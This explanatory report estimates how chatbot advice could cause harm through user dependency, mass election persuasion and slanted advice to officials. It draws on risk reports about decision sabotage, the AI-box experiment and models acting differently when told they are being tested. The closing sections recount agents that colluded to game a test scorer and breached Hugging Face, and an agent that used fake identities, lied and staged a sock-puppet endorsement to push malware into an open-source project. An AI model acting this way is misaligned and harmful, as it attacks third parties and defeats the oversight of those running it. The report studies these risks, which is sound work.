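The first three rows measure potential, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people's beliefs were actually distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say they should have trusted their own intuition. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice don't return to tell the chatbot.

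Severe dependency in this study means that someone can't function without the AI. One group of users asked it what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Reliance in Oberman's sense is far more ordinary. A driver who follows every turn without checking wouldn't appear in the table. Neither would a council engineer who pastes in the assistant's code unread, because the screening removed technical work. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so someone who opens fifty conversations a day is counted fifty times.

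Consistent with Oberman's model, the study found that users who showed more dependency were more likely to have conversations with potential for harm, and that those conversations were more likely to show signs of actual harm. Contrary to the model, Claude didn't seem to cultivate that dependency. People asked for verdicts and scripts, Claude supplied them without pushing in any particular direction, and people usually accepted them with little resistance. This is evidence of influence without a goal. It also means η depends heavily on the user, so a developer can't estimate it from the model's messages alone.

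User ratings suggest that approval and dependence go together. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or judgment, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it.

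These results bear on two of Oberman's assumptions. They give some support to the assumption that people who defer to an AI approve of it more, though the study compared different conversations and didn't track whether one person's ratings rose with her reliance. They also suggest that a validating reply may get more immediate approval than a plain one. If so, c is zero or negative, and keeping sessions short would not remove the incentive. A training method that waited for the drop after regret would weaken the incentive by penalizing bad advice.

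Developers don't have to train directly on thumbs-up ratings, and another test by Sharma and colleagues shows that the choice matters. They took a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model's scores to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so this preference model provided little incentive to build dependence and little protection against it.

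In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common over the year. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain all of this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers looked at each conversation separately and never followed a user over time, so the trend can't show that anybody's reliance grew or be used to calculate η and δ.

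Memory resets may not work for the most serious attachments. In one group of conversations, users treated the AI as a romantic partner and kept "memory files" of names, anniversaries and shared history so that they could restore the relationship in a new session. If a developer wiped the chatbot's memory every 15 rounds, these users could restore it from their files.

### Measuring reliance in one organisation

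An organisation can estimate its own figures by tracking the same people for a few months. Suppose the council's grants officers follow the assistant's advice without opening the application file in 20% of cases, and in 28% a month later. The council then switches the assistant off for a month. When the officers get it back, they follow its advice without opening the file in 21% of cases.

Each month counts as one round. Reliance fell from 0.28 to 0.21 during the month the assistant was off, so δ is 0.25. During the month of use, 0.28 = 0.75 × 0.20 + η × 0.80, so η is about 0.16. If δ and η stay constant, reliance will level off at 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25), or about 39%. A reading of 60% a year later would mean that the estimate was wrong or that something had changed, such as the model version or an officer's workload.

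The figure wouldn't show whether the officers were right to stop checking. To find out, the council could add some practice applications with deliberately bad recommendations and count how many of those recommendations the officers approved. If the officers caught nearly all of them at the start but only half of them a year later, the council would know that they had become worse at noticing bad advice.

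## Adding up small effects over millions of users

An AI influence too weak to notice in one office could still change a national result if it reached enough people. Although a council can track what a few officers do with an assistant's advice, nobody can do that for all the users of a public chatbot. Elections are the easiest case to work through because votes are simple to count.

### The estimate

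The total effect is a product of five quantities:

net effect = people reached × share who discuss the matter × chance that a conversation changes the decision × share of changes that last × net direction

Net direction is the share of changes that favour one side minus the share that favour the other. It is 1 if every change goes the same way, 0.2 if 60% go one way and 40% the other, and 0 if they split evenly.

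Suppose an election has two candidates and 100 million voters. If 10% of the voters discuss it with the same AI model, 2% of those switch candidates as a result, and nobody switches back before polling day, then 200,000 voters have switched. If they all switch to the same candidate, she gains 200,000 votes and her rival loses 200,000, so the margin between them changes by 400,000.

If each switch is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel. They rarely cancel exactly, just as 200,000 coin tosses rarely give exactly 100,000 heads. The typical difference between one candidate's gains and losses is the square root of the number of switches:

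√200,000 ≈ 450 votes

Just as many people have changed their minds, but the net effect is about 450 times smaller. If the switches lean even slightly towards one candidate, with 52.5% in her favour and 47.5% in her opponent's, she gains a net 10,000 votes, more than twenty times what chance would typically give her. The gap widens as the audience grows. A hundred times as many switches would make the random difference only ten times larger, but the effect of the lean a hundred times larger.

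The estimate doesn't depend on why the model leans towards one candidate. A model with the goal of electing her would push voters towards her, and so would a model whose training data happened to make her policies sound more sensible. A goal could still help if it led the model to focus on the voters most likely to change the result, for example undecided voters in close districts, but a bias shared across conversations is enough to produce the 200,000 votes.

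Sycophancy has much less effect on this total. A chatbot that agrees with everybody encourages people to vote as they already intended, and in an evenly divided country, any votes it does change will roughly cancel out.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) describes a survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October, shortly before the November midterm elections. 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, and 40% of those wanted suggestions on how to vote. That is about 3% of adults, or roughly 8 million people, close to the 10 million in the invented election. But the 8 million were using several different chatbots and voting in hundreds of separate contests.

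Other surveys found more use. The news site Lebanon24 reports one by the National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center researchers, in which 25% of Americans had used chatbots to learn about candidates, up from 14% two weeks earlier. Only about 22% had much confidence that AI would give them neutral information. AI reaches still more people through summaries in search results, including people who never open a chatbot. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports an Institute for Strategic Dialogue finding that 60% of Americans read these summaries. A summary probably changes fewer minds than a conversation does, so an estimate that counts summary readers should use a lower chance of changing each person's mind.

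Before the vote, the main chatbots usually declined to choose a candidate. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) tested this by sending questions through the ChatGPT accounts of about 160 volunteers in five states with close Senate races. When a question named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT picked a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. When the researchers asked about a week after the election whom the volunteer should have voted for, it picked a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, mostly Democrats. The results are preliminary, and the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the question's past tense.

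If 8 million people had each asked ChatGPT one such question, the earlier rate would have produced about 28,000 recommendations and the later rate about 440,000. Some of those recommendations might have been good, since one candidate may be the best match for someone who cares most about childcare.

The audit also measured partisan slant. On a scale from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), two AI judges rated answers to news questions at about −0.9 both before and after the election. Accurate answers about an unpopular Republican administration might receive the same score. Answers that drew on ChatGPT's memory of the user also leaned slightly towards the user's party, though after the election this lean was small enough to be due to chance.

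Nobody measured whether any of these answers changed a vote. In the trial by Aldahoul and colleagues, models that were free to talk naturally had no detectable effect on people's policy views. The 2% in the invented election is therefore an assumption, and the true figure for ordinary political conversations could be close to zero.

Chatbots may influence voters more in minor contests, where people know less about the candidates. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters said they rely on chatbots for races with little news coverage. One of them, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration, it described the sitting senator's record in detail but had found less about her challenger's views. If this is common, chatbots may give fuller accounts of incumbents in hundreds of contests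 at once, without anyone intending to favor them.

Candidates can also lose votes when chatbots misinform people about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots by a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 5.9% of their answers about voting procedures contained errors that could mislead voters, for example by making them miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on a third of these questions, compared with a tenth for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that the test may have bypassed some of Claude's safeguards, but the non-profit said it had found similar results through the ordinary website. A wrong deadline favours neither party in itself, but if most of a chatbot's users support one party, that party will lose more votes.

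### Fading, rivals and campaigns

The invented election example assumed that every switch lasts and that nothing counteracts the influence. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Net votes gained |
|---|---|
| 10% of voters discuss the contest, and every switch lasts and goes the same way | 200,000 |
| Only 40% of switches last until polling day | 80,000 |
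| Only 3% of voters discuss the contest with the model | 24,000 |
| 60% of the switches go one way and 40% the other | 4,800 |
| A rival model has half as many such conversations and leans equally far the other way | 2,400 |

The 40% is roughly the share of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after a month. Someone who asks a chatbot on the morning of the election has no time to change back, so much less of the effect could be lost when conversations happen close to the vote. The lean still matters after all these reductions, because if the first model's 24,000 lasting switches had gone in random directions, the typical net gain would have been about 155 votes.

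A rival model cancels part of the effect only if it is biased in the opposite direction. This would often be the case if two companies' models each favoured their own maker. But all the models may share a bias, as they did with the Democratic lean and the inflated AI salaries. David Rand of Cornell University advises voters to compare several models' answers (Marketplace, *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI*, 2026), which would catch one model's mistakes but not a shared bias.

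Rival campaigns also work to offset such effects. Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter. At that rate, offsetting 200,000 votes would cost $20 million, and offsetting 4,800 would cost $480,000. But a campaign would first have to notice that it was losing votes. In an electorate of 100 million, 200,000 votes is 0.2 percentage points, far too small a change for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

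The $100 figure depends heavily on how much of a video's effect is assumed to survive outside an experiment, where people pay less attention. Chen and colleagues started with a video that still raised support for a policy by roughly 5 percentage points five weeks later. They asked 12 experts what share of such an effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but to be cautious, Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, which leaves 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand viewings, that comes to $100 per person persuaded. With the median answer, it would be about $7.

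The chatbot estimate includes no such reduction, so the comparison favours chatbots. The three ways of recruiting people cost between $2.39 and $3.68 per conversation, and dividing by the same 5 percentage points gives $48 to $74 per person persuaded. On the experts' median view, video advertising would be much cheaper. All these figures also count people who came to support a policy, and winning support for a policy is easier than changing someone's vote.

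Recruitment was the main obstacle for chatbots. Of 8,253 people who saw one advertisement inviting them to chat, only 73 wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, and that approaching every American user of a survey platform would win 5,500. A month of video advertising would win 21,000 votes, even assuming the cautious 1%.

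A company with a popular assistant already has the audience that a campaign must pay to reach. Chen and colleagues spent about 5 cents per conversation to run their chatbot, so if 5 percentage points of the persuasive effect lasted, the company would spend about $1 per person persuaded. But users would have to raise the subject themselves, and the company would risk its reputation if anyone found out. A bias shared across the assistant's conversations adds no expense, because it can influence users without anyone deciding to use it.

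### Arguments that mass persuasion could lead to catastrophe

Writers who see mass persuasion as a possible route to catastrophe mostly worry that it would weaken a society's ability to govern itself. A few hundred thousand changed votes or a mispriced investment would not threaten civilisation.

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo considered chatbots along with other technologies for changing minds, such as systems that choose what people read. He argued that political and religious movements would use such tools to keep their members and win new ones. The largest movements would have the most money and data, so they could build the best tools and grow further. A few powerful ideologies might come to dominate, and people who held them would find it harder to compromise or to recognise new dangers, including those from AI. The resulting disaster might be a war or a failure to control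 a later, more capable AI system.

He labelled the post speculation and expected the deterioration to be gradual and fairly small. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than misalignment. The argument also gives little support to the idea that an AI could win people over to an arbitrary goal. People use these tools to spread beliefs they already find attractive, and a model promoting something bizarre would have to compete with those beliefs.

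Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, described how an ordinary assistant could gain this kind of influence. It answers everyday questions well, and because people can check those answers, they come to trust it on ones they can't check. Eventually they read the news through its summaries and find it hard to switch products. She gave a 30% chance that developers could build such an assistant at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods, and called her figures "very made-up numbers".

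In one of her scenarios, users reward assistants for giving strong arguments for what they already believe and weak versions of the opposing case. This would do harm even without pushing all users in the same direction. Suppose a chatbot makes a million left-wing voters and a million right-wing voters equally more extreme. The net effect on the vote is zero, but their representatives may no longer be able to agree on a budget or a response to an epidemic. The formula for votes would miss this harm because it cancels out changes in opposite directions.

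Princeton CITP found a slight pull towards the user's own party, but people in the study by Conlon and Schwardmann moved closer together after talking to an ordinary chatbot. Barnes had several reasons to doubt the threat from persuasion: evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short conversations with strangers, past fears about new media had often been exaggerated, and a more capable AI might soon arrive and make persuasion a minor part of the problem. She judged the threat "maybe 10x smaller" than the standard one of a misaligned AI seeking power, though she thought the two overlap and that perhaps a quarter of the standard scenarios would involve large-scale persuasion.

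In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the systems that run society through existing trends and incentives, even if no AI is hostile or aims for this result and there is no single breakthrough. Much of this argument concerns AI that does people's jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps out a version in which AI displaces workers until many can no longer afford basic necessities. A chatbot that only gives advice contributes less directly. It could help managers plan the layoffs or lead officials to stop forming their own opinions, but it would depend on other people and machines to act.

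These scenarios also depend on AI development continuing while society weakens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of them, notes that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment or political breakdown might cut investment in AI or provoke a ban, which could slow the process before people had lost control.

### From a changed result to a catastrophe

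If the model's lean does move 200,000 votes in the invented election, the winner changes only when the favoured candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 0.4 percentage points. If every result from a ten-point defeat to a ten-point victory were equally likely, the chance of such a narrow defeat would be 2%.

A lean that affects many contests has more chances to change a result. On the same assumptions, it would change about nine of the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives, all in favour of one party. The true number would be lower because most districts are less competitive than assumed, but a few seats can decide which party controls the House.

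Three more things have to go wrong before a different winner leads to catastrophe. The winner must do something far more dangerous than her opponent would have done. Legislators, courts and officials must go along with it or fail to stop it. The harm must become irreversible before anyone can remove her. If each of these had a one-in-ten chance, the original 2% would fall to 0.002%.

Those chances are invented too, and they could be higher if the lean came from a goal. A shared bias might favour a reckless candidate by accident, but it wouldn't then help her overcome resistance in the courts. A model pursuing a particular outcome could persuade voters to elect her, help her staff draft the orders and reassure officials who had doubts. Having a goal would therefore add little to the number of votes shifted, but it would help much more with a plan that has several stages, since the later stages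 require different advice to different people. The model would still face the problems of memory and feedback that make it hard to carry out a joint plan across separate conversations.

Institutions can correct a bad result without knowing that a chatbot helped cause it, because voters can turn against a government they dislike. In a survey of about 80,000 voters in the 2026 midterms, AP (2026) found that about 4 in 10 wanted their vote to express opposition to President Trump. About 7 in 10 voters under 30 backed a Democrat for the House, after splitting roughly evenly in the 2024 presidential election. They were only about a tenth of voters, but a swing of that size among them shifts the national vote by about two points, or 2 million votes in an electorate of 100 million. That is ten times as many votes as the model moved in the invented election.

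This kind of correction depends on people being able to see that things are going badly. If they learn about the government's record from the same assistants that helped elect it, the assistants' lean may also affect how they judge that record. The government would have little reason to remove a lean that benefits it. Barnes feared a point after which those who control persuasive systems could take over any effort to make AI truthful. She thought widespread use of truthful assistants before then could protect people. Independent audits would also help, but they have to be quick. Princeton CITP published its comparison three weeks after the election, which was too late to affect the result but soon enough to inform the rules for the next one.

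Financial markets can move faster than elections. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a million customers that their bank is in trouble, and each withdraws £5,000 that day. The bank loses £5 billion in deposits and may really be in trouble by the evening, even though the chatbot had no goal of causing its collapse. A central bank can lend it money and a government can guarantee its deposits, so a single failure need not spread. The danger would be greater if the same answer caused runs on many banks at once, before the authorities had worked out why customers were withdrawing their money.

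## Tracing the path through one well-placed user

A central bank official who decides whether to lend to a failing bank can affect its survival as much as a million depositors can. If she asks a chatbot about that decision, a single conversation could have very large effects, even if the chatbot influences no one else. The same is true of a minister responding to a cyberattack, or a researcher at an AI company judging whether a new model is safe to release. A one-time decision also gives errors no chance to cancel out, as scattered errors largely do across a million voters.

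### The links in the chain

For a chatbot's slanted advice to do harm this way, five things have to happen:

1. The official consults the chatbot about the decision.
2. The chatbot can tell from the conversation how much is at stake.
3. It slants its advice.
4. She follows the advice.
5. Nobody who reviews her decision catches the problem in time.

Suppose she does consult it. Say there is a 0.3 chance that it can tell what is at stake, a 0.5 chance that it then slants its advice, a 0.5 chance that she follows slanted advice, and a 0.2 chance that the reviewers miss it. These numbers are invented. The chance that a slanted decision takes effect is

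0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015

That is 1.5% for one decision. If officials make 100 such decisions with the chatbot's help and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one slanted decision takes effect is

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

A small risk in each decision therefore makes trouble likely over enough decisions. Halving any of the four chances halves the risk per decision. The bank can do little about what the model recognises or whether it slants its advice, but it can train its officials and improve its reviews.

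The second link matters only if the model limits its bias to important decisions. A model with a fixed bias towards rescuing large banks would give the same advice to a student writing an essay. For that model, the 0.3 no longer applies and the risk rises to 5% per decision, but an auditor could find the bias by asking about ordinary cases.

### When the decisions are not independent

The 78% could be far too high or too low, because the same model advises on every decision and people react to what they discover. The table shows the results under different assumptions about the 100 decisions.

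| Assumption | Chance that at least one slanted decision takes effect |
|---|---|
| All the decisions are independent | 78% |
| There are even odds that the model always slants its advice when it recognises the stakes, or never does | 48% |
| Reviewers consult the same model, and miss 60% of slanted decisions instead of 20% | 99% |
| The first slanted decision that reviewers catch ends the practice | 20% |
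| Reviewers consult the same model, and the first one they catch ends the practice | 60% |

The 48% comes from reading the 0.5 differently. The 0.5 may mean that the model slants half of the important decisions, or that we have no idea whether it slants any of them. On the second reading, either the model slants none of a bank's decisions, or it does slant them and the bank will almost certainly suffer at least once.

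The risk is greater if reviewers use the same chatbot as the official. A deputy who asks it whether the official's reasoning is sound may get an answer with the same slant and mistake it for an independent opinion.

Detection lowers the risk. If the bank stops using the chatbot as soon as reviewers catch one slanted decision, a slanted decision can get through only if reviewers miss the first one an official adopts. Over 100 decisions, an official is almost certain to adopt at least one, so the overall risk is about the same as the chance that reviewers miss it, which is 20% if they work independently and 60% if they ask the same model. But the reviewers have to realise that the chatbot was at fault. If they correct the decision as they would any other mistake, the bank will keep using the chatbot. In the humanities grants case, nobody had told the agency's acting chairman that a chatbot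 wrote the rationales he was reading.

Anthropic relies on this effect of detection in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview when it considers whether the model might undermine the company's safety research through a few well-chosen actions. Anthropic expects that catching even a low percentage of these attempts would probably prevent serious harm, because staff would then look for similar attempts and deal with most of them. It adds that most of the harm could be reversed if caught reasonably quickly.

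That condition is essential. If reviewers catch one attempt in ten, an average of nine succeed before the first catch. A laboratory can rerun nine misleading experiments, but a central bank can't reopen a bank that collapsed because an official refused it a loan.

### The AI-box experiment

People are more likely to follow bad advice if they can't resist a determined persuader. The best-known test of this resistance is the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which a confined "AI" tries to talk its guard, called the gatekeeper, into releasing it. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002. Each game was a private text chat of at least two hours, and Yudkowsky promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they didn't release him.

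After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules and said he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but can refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky has won as the AI but won't explain how, and he describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

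Other people's games had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage had lost a game in January 2013 and lost two more that September. Out of many games, Tuxedage knew of very few AI wins, and thought gatekeepers should win by default.

One win is enough to show that text alone can persuade someone who has firmly decided to refuse. But a handful of games can't show how often this happens, especially when the players volunteered and both Yudkowsky and Tuxedage have kept their winning arguments secret. Yudkowsky played only against people who favoured boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. They may have been unusually stubborn, or unusually willing to follow an argument wherever it led.

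The games are even weaker evidence about someone with colleagues and time to think, because Yudkowsky's rules exclude both. The gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and can't consult real friends. If he asks for a week to consider, the AI player can announce that the week has passed and continue. The central bank official would have actual time to think, and a board might also need persuading. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers but left it for others to try.

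A real week might matter a good deal. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage, was soon unsure whether that was the right decision, and after more thought no longer stood by it. A rule that large loans take effect only after several days would give an official time to reconsider too, though it would be little use during a bank run.

In one way, though, the official is easier to influence than a gatekeeper, because she came for help and hasn't resolved to refuse anything. The rules also leave out the main danger in a chat-only deployment, which is that people act on the AI's answers. The AI doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts its blueprint for a complex machine, even if a real AI could use the machine to escape.

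### Slanted advice to governments

Anthropic calls the deliberate version of this danger "decision sabotage". A model commits it by shaping the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers to influence government actions in ways that serve its own interests or increase its ability to act. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, listed decision sabotage in major governments among nine possible routes to harm. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible".

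In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that most of the risk lay in the use of its models at leading AI companies, and that governments accounted for a large majority of the rest. It gave three reasons to think the danger from governments was small:

- **Goals.** Anthropic had found no coherent goals or tendencies that would lead Claude to sabotage government decisions. It considered this strong protection.
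- **Limited use.** Governments adopt new technology cautiously, and AI models don't have a reputation for being highly reliable. It considered this moderate protection.
- **Detection.** Officials would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards catastrophe, either in the model's visible reasoning or because its recommendations were clumsy or hard to explain. It considered this weak protection, since it can't monitor governments nearly as well as its own staff.

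The argument from goals depends on how governments make decisions. Anthropic expects that sabotage would require a model to choose what to show many officials and advisers over many interactions, without making anyone suspicious. A model that misbehaved only occasionally couldn't do that. The argument is persuasive for a tax reform that passes through a dozen offices, but less so for an official who must decide by midnight whether to rescue a bank, because one bad answer could be enough to sabotage the decision.

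The tests behind it were also limited. Anthropic describes its checks of how Claude behaves in government settings as a few very lightweight assessments. It thinks an adversary is unlikely to plant a hidden behaviour successfully, but admits that it knows too little about how governments use its models to be confident of catching one. It tested a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted for classified work, which cooperated more with requests that would ordinarily count as misuse but showed little or no change on measures of deception and sabotage.

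The protection that comes from governments' limited use of language models could disappear without any change to the model. Anthropic says its conclusions would come into doubt if it learned that a major government where Claude is in use relied on any language model enough to let it heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Officials may come to rely on a model because it has become more accurate. A rare slanted answer would then be more dangerous because they would be more likely to trust it.

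Anthropic has since become more worried about misalignment in general. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents are weak evidence about the advice models give officials, because a model can break a rule during a computer task without having any tendency to favor particular government policies.

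In high-stakes simulations that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents coached humans to disclose confidential information and mislabelled transcripts in ways that affected later events. A chat-only adviser could also coach someone, since that takes only words, but these simulations put agents in invented situations and don't show how often such an adviser would behave this way.

### Officials and military staff

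Experts may be less inclined than other people to follow a machine's bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people at the United States Military Academy, which trains army officers, had a better sense than the general public of how far to trust AI. They were also less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The researchers think training can reduce the bias.

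If so, the 0.5 chance that the official follows slanted advice may be too high an estimate for trained staff. But the study leaves middle- and late-career officers, who usually make the larger decisions, to future research. The researchers also point out that procedure can override good training. If an army's standing instructions call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, a sceptical officer may follow its bad advice anyway. And even someone whose trust in a system matches its record will follow a slanted answer that looks as sound as the others.

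The advice may be wrong without being slanted. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), researchers gave commercial language models real proposals from the Romanian Senate and compared the models' reasoning with the official memoranda explaining each law. They concluded that confabulation, in which a model makes up plausible material, was a greater risk than a stable political lean. How much the models made up depended on the task and on how well their training data covered the subject.

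An invented legal precedent can do as much damage as a political bias when a senator is voting on a single bill. The study compared documents and did not observe senators making decisions, so it measures how often the advice goes wrong but not how often anyone would follow it.

Military commands offer a harder case, because the decisions are urgent and secrecy limits who can check them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the US military's European Command, which could give a model data on recent Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. The model can't detect whether its data omits something important, such as a private message from Moscow that morning. The commander would still choose, but might not notice that the best option was missing from the list. Leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow things down until tempers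 cool, and a model asked only for ways to deter an attack may not suggest that.

The command's choice of model could also matter. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, though nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Models from different developers behaved in systematically different ways in the study's simulated nuclear crises. A staff officer who asked two of them the same question might therefore discover that the recommended response depended on the model. She would be less likely to learn this by asking one model twice.

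Testing a model may not show an organisation what advice the model will give its staff. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models played the leader of a country and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the probability of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

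That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing to fight. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rating fell from about 27 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which fact had the largest effect, from the probability of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian casualties for 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilian casualties was mixed.

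A defence ministry that vetted a model with questions labelled as safety tests could therefore end up with a more warlike adviser than it expected. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and the result is compatible with models just responding to a mention of human values. The models were also playing leaders instead of advising them. Still, a ministry can protect itself with little effort by asking the model the same questions with and without any sign of a test.

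### Engineers and AI researchers

Suppose an engineer at a payments company asks a chatbot how to verify that a payment instruction is genuine, and pastes the code it suggests into the company's system. A flaw in that code could affect every payment for years. The chatbot has no access to the system, but the engineer does, and whether the flaw gets through depends on the colleague who reviews her work.

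The quality of review can vary widely within one organisation. In the Mythos report, Anthropic says its staff review security-relevant code much more consistently than code for early-stage research. The payments engineer's code would probably be reviewed carefully, while a sales forecast script that an analyst wrote with the same chatbot might not be reviewed at all.

Advice that never becomes code is even harder to review. Anthropic expects its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. Suppose an AI researcher gets a strange result in a safety test and asks a chatbot what it means. The chatbot says the cause was a measurement error, so she doesn't investigate further. If the explanation is wrong, reviewers will have no faulty code or follow-up experiment to examine.

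This makes AI researchers especially important among well-placed users, since a mistaken judgement about one model can affect the training or release of the next. Anthropic thinks Mythos is unlikely to have consistent goals that would lead it to mislead researchers. It accepts that the model might occasionally misbehave in unusual circumstances, but thinks these are somewhat unlikely to coincide with the most important decisions. Anthropic is far less able to monitor what Claude does at other AI companies. It forbids those companies to use Claude to develop competing frontier models, but considers the ban weak protection, partly because privacy limits enforcement.

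There is some evidence of small slants in technical advice. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to refuse fewer requests, then tested it and found a mild increase in self-serving bias in tasks such as recommending AI systems to users, which led to somewhat misleading statements. The company doesn't generally use that version for ordinary advice, and the bias stayed within the very low range of its other recent models. A purchasing manager who relied on such a recommendation could still buy the wrong system for a whole company.

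To estimate how often flaws pass review, a company can plant harmless but realistic ones and count how many its reviewers miss. If they miss 4 out of 20, the best estimate of the miss rate is 20%, but with so few flaws the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%. If the other probabilities in the central bank example stay the same, the risk per decision would be between 0.6% and 3.2%. The planted flaws should include bad design advice and mistaken readings of results as well as faulty code, because reviewers who are good at spotting one kind may be bad at spotting the others.

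The company should also have its reviewers look for half of the planted flaws without any AI and the other half with the model that gave the advice. If they miss 4 out of 20 on their own but 12 out of 20 with the model's help, it should have them review important decisions without that model, or with a different one that it has tested the same way.

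## Comparing influence through talk with direct action

A chatbot's advice changes things only if people act on it, whether they are a central banker, an engineer or a million voters. An AI agent, which uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can act directly. Two incidents in July 2026 show how much difference that makes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

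OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag. While looking for clues about the scorer, they turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 of them joined an attack on it.

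On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. At about 04:40 the next morning, it made a Hugging Face server return private files. By about 16:00, another agent could run its own code on the company's servers, and by the following morning agents had reached private databases. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

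The breach was serious but far from catastrophic. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Even so, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" when giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

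### The open-source maintainer

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that its own agents had gone beyond their task. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

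In the most serious run, the agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer must accept it. The agent researched two maintainers, emailed them under invented names and opened a second account to endorse its own code. When an outsider, identified by SC Media (2026) as Sinan Can Demir, warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second account's endorsement a few minutes after its denial so that the endorsement would look independent. A maintainer refused the code.

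The agent resorted to persuasion because a person held the one permission it lacked. The rest of the plan required tools, so a chat-only system couldn't have opened the accounts, sent the emails or timed the posts.

A chat-only system could get the same malicious code into the project if a regular contributor asked it to fix a crash and submitted its answer under her own name. The maintainer would then have no fake accounts to notice and might already trust the contributor. But the system would have to wait for someone who worked on that project to ask for help.

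### The two routes side by side

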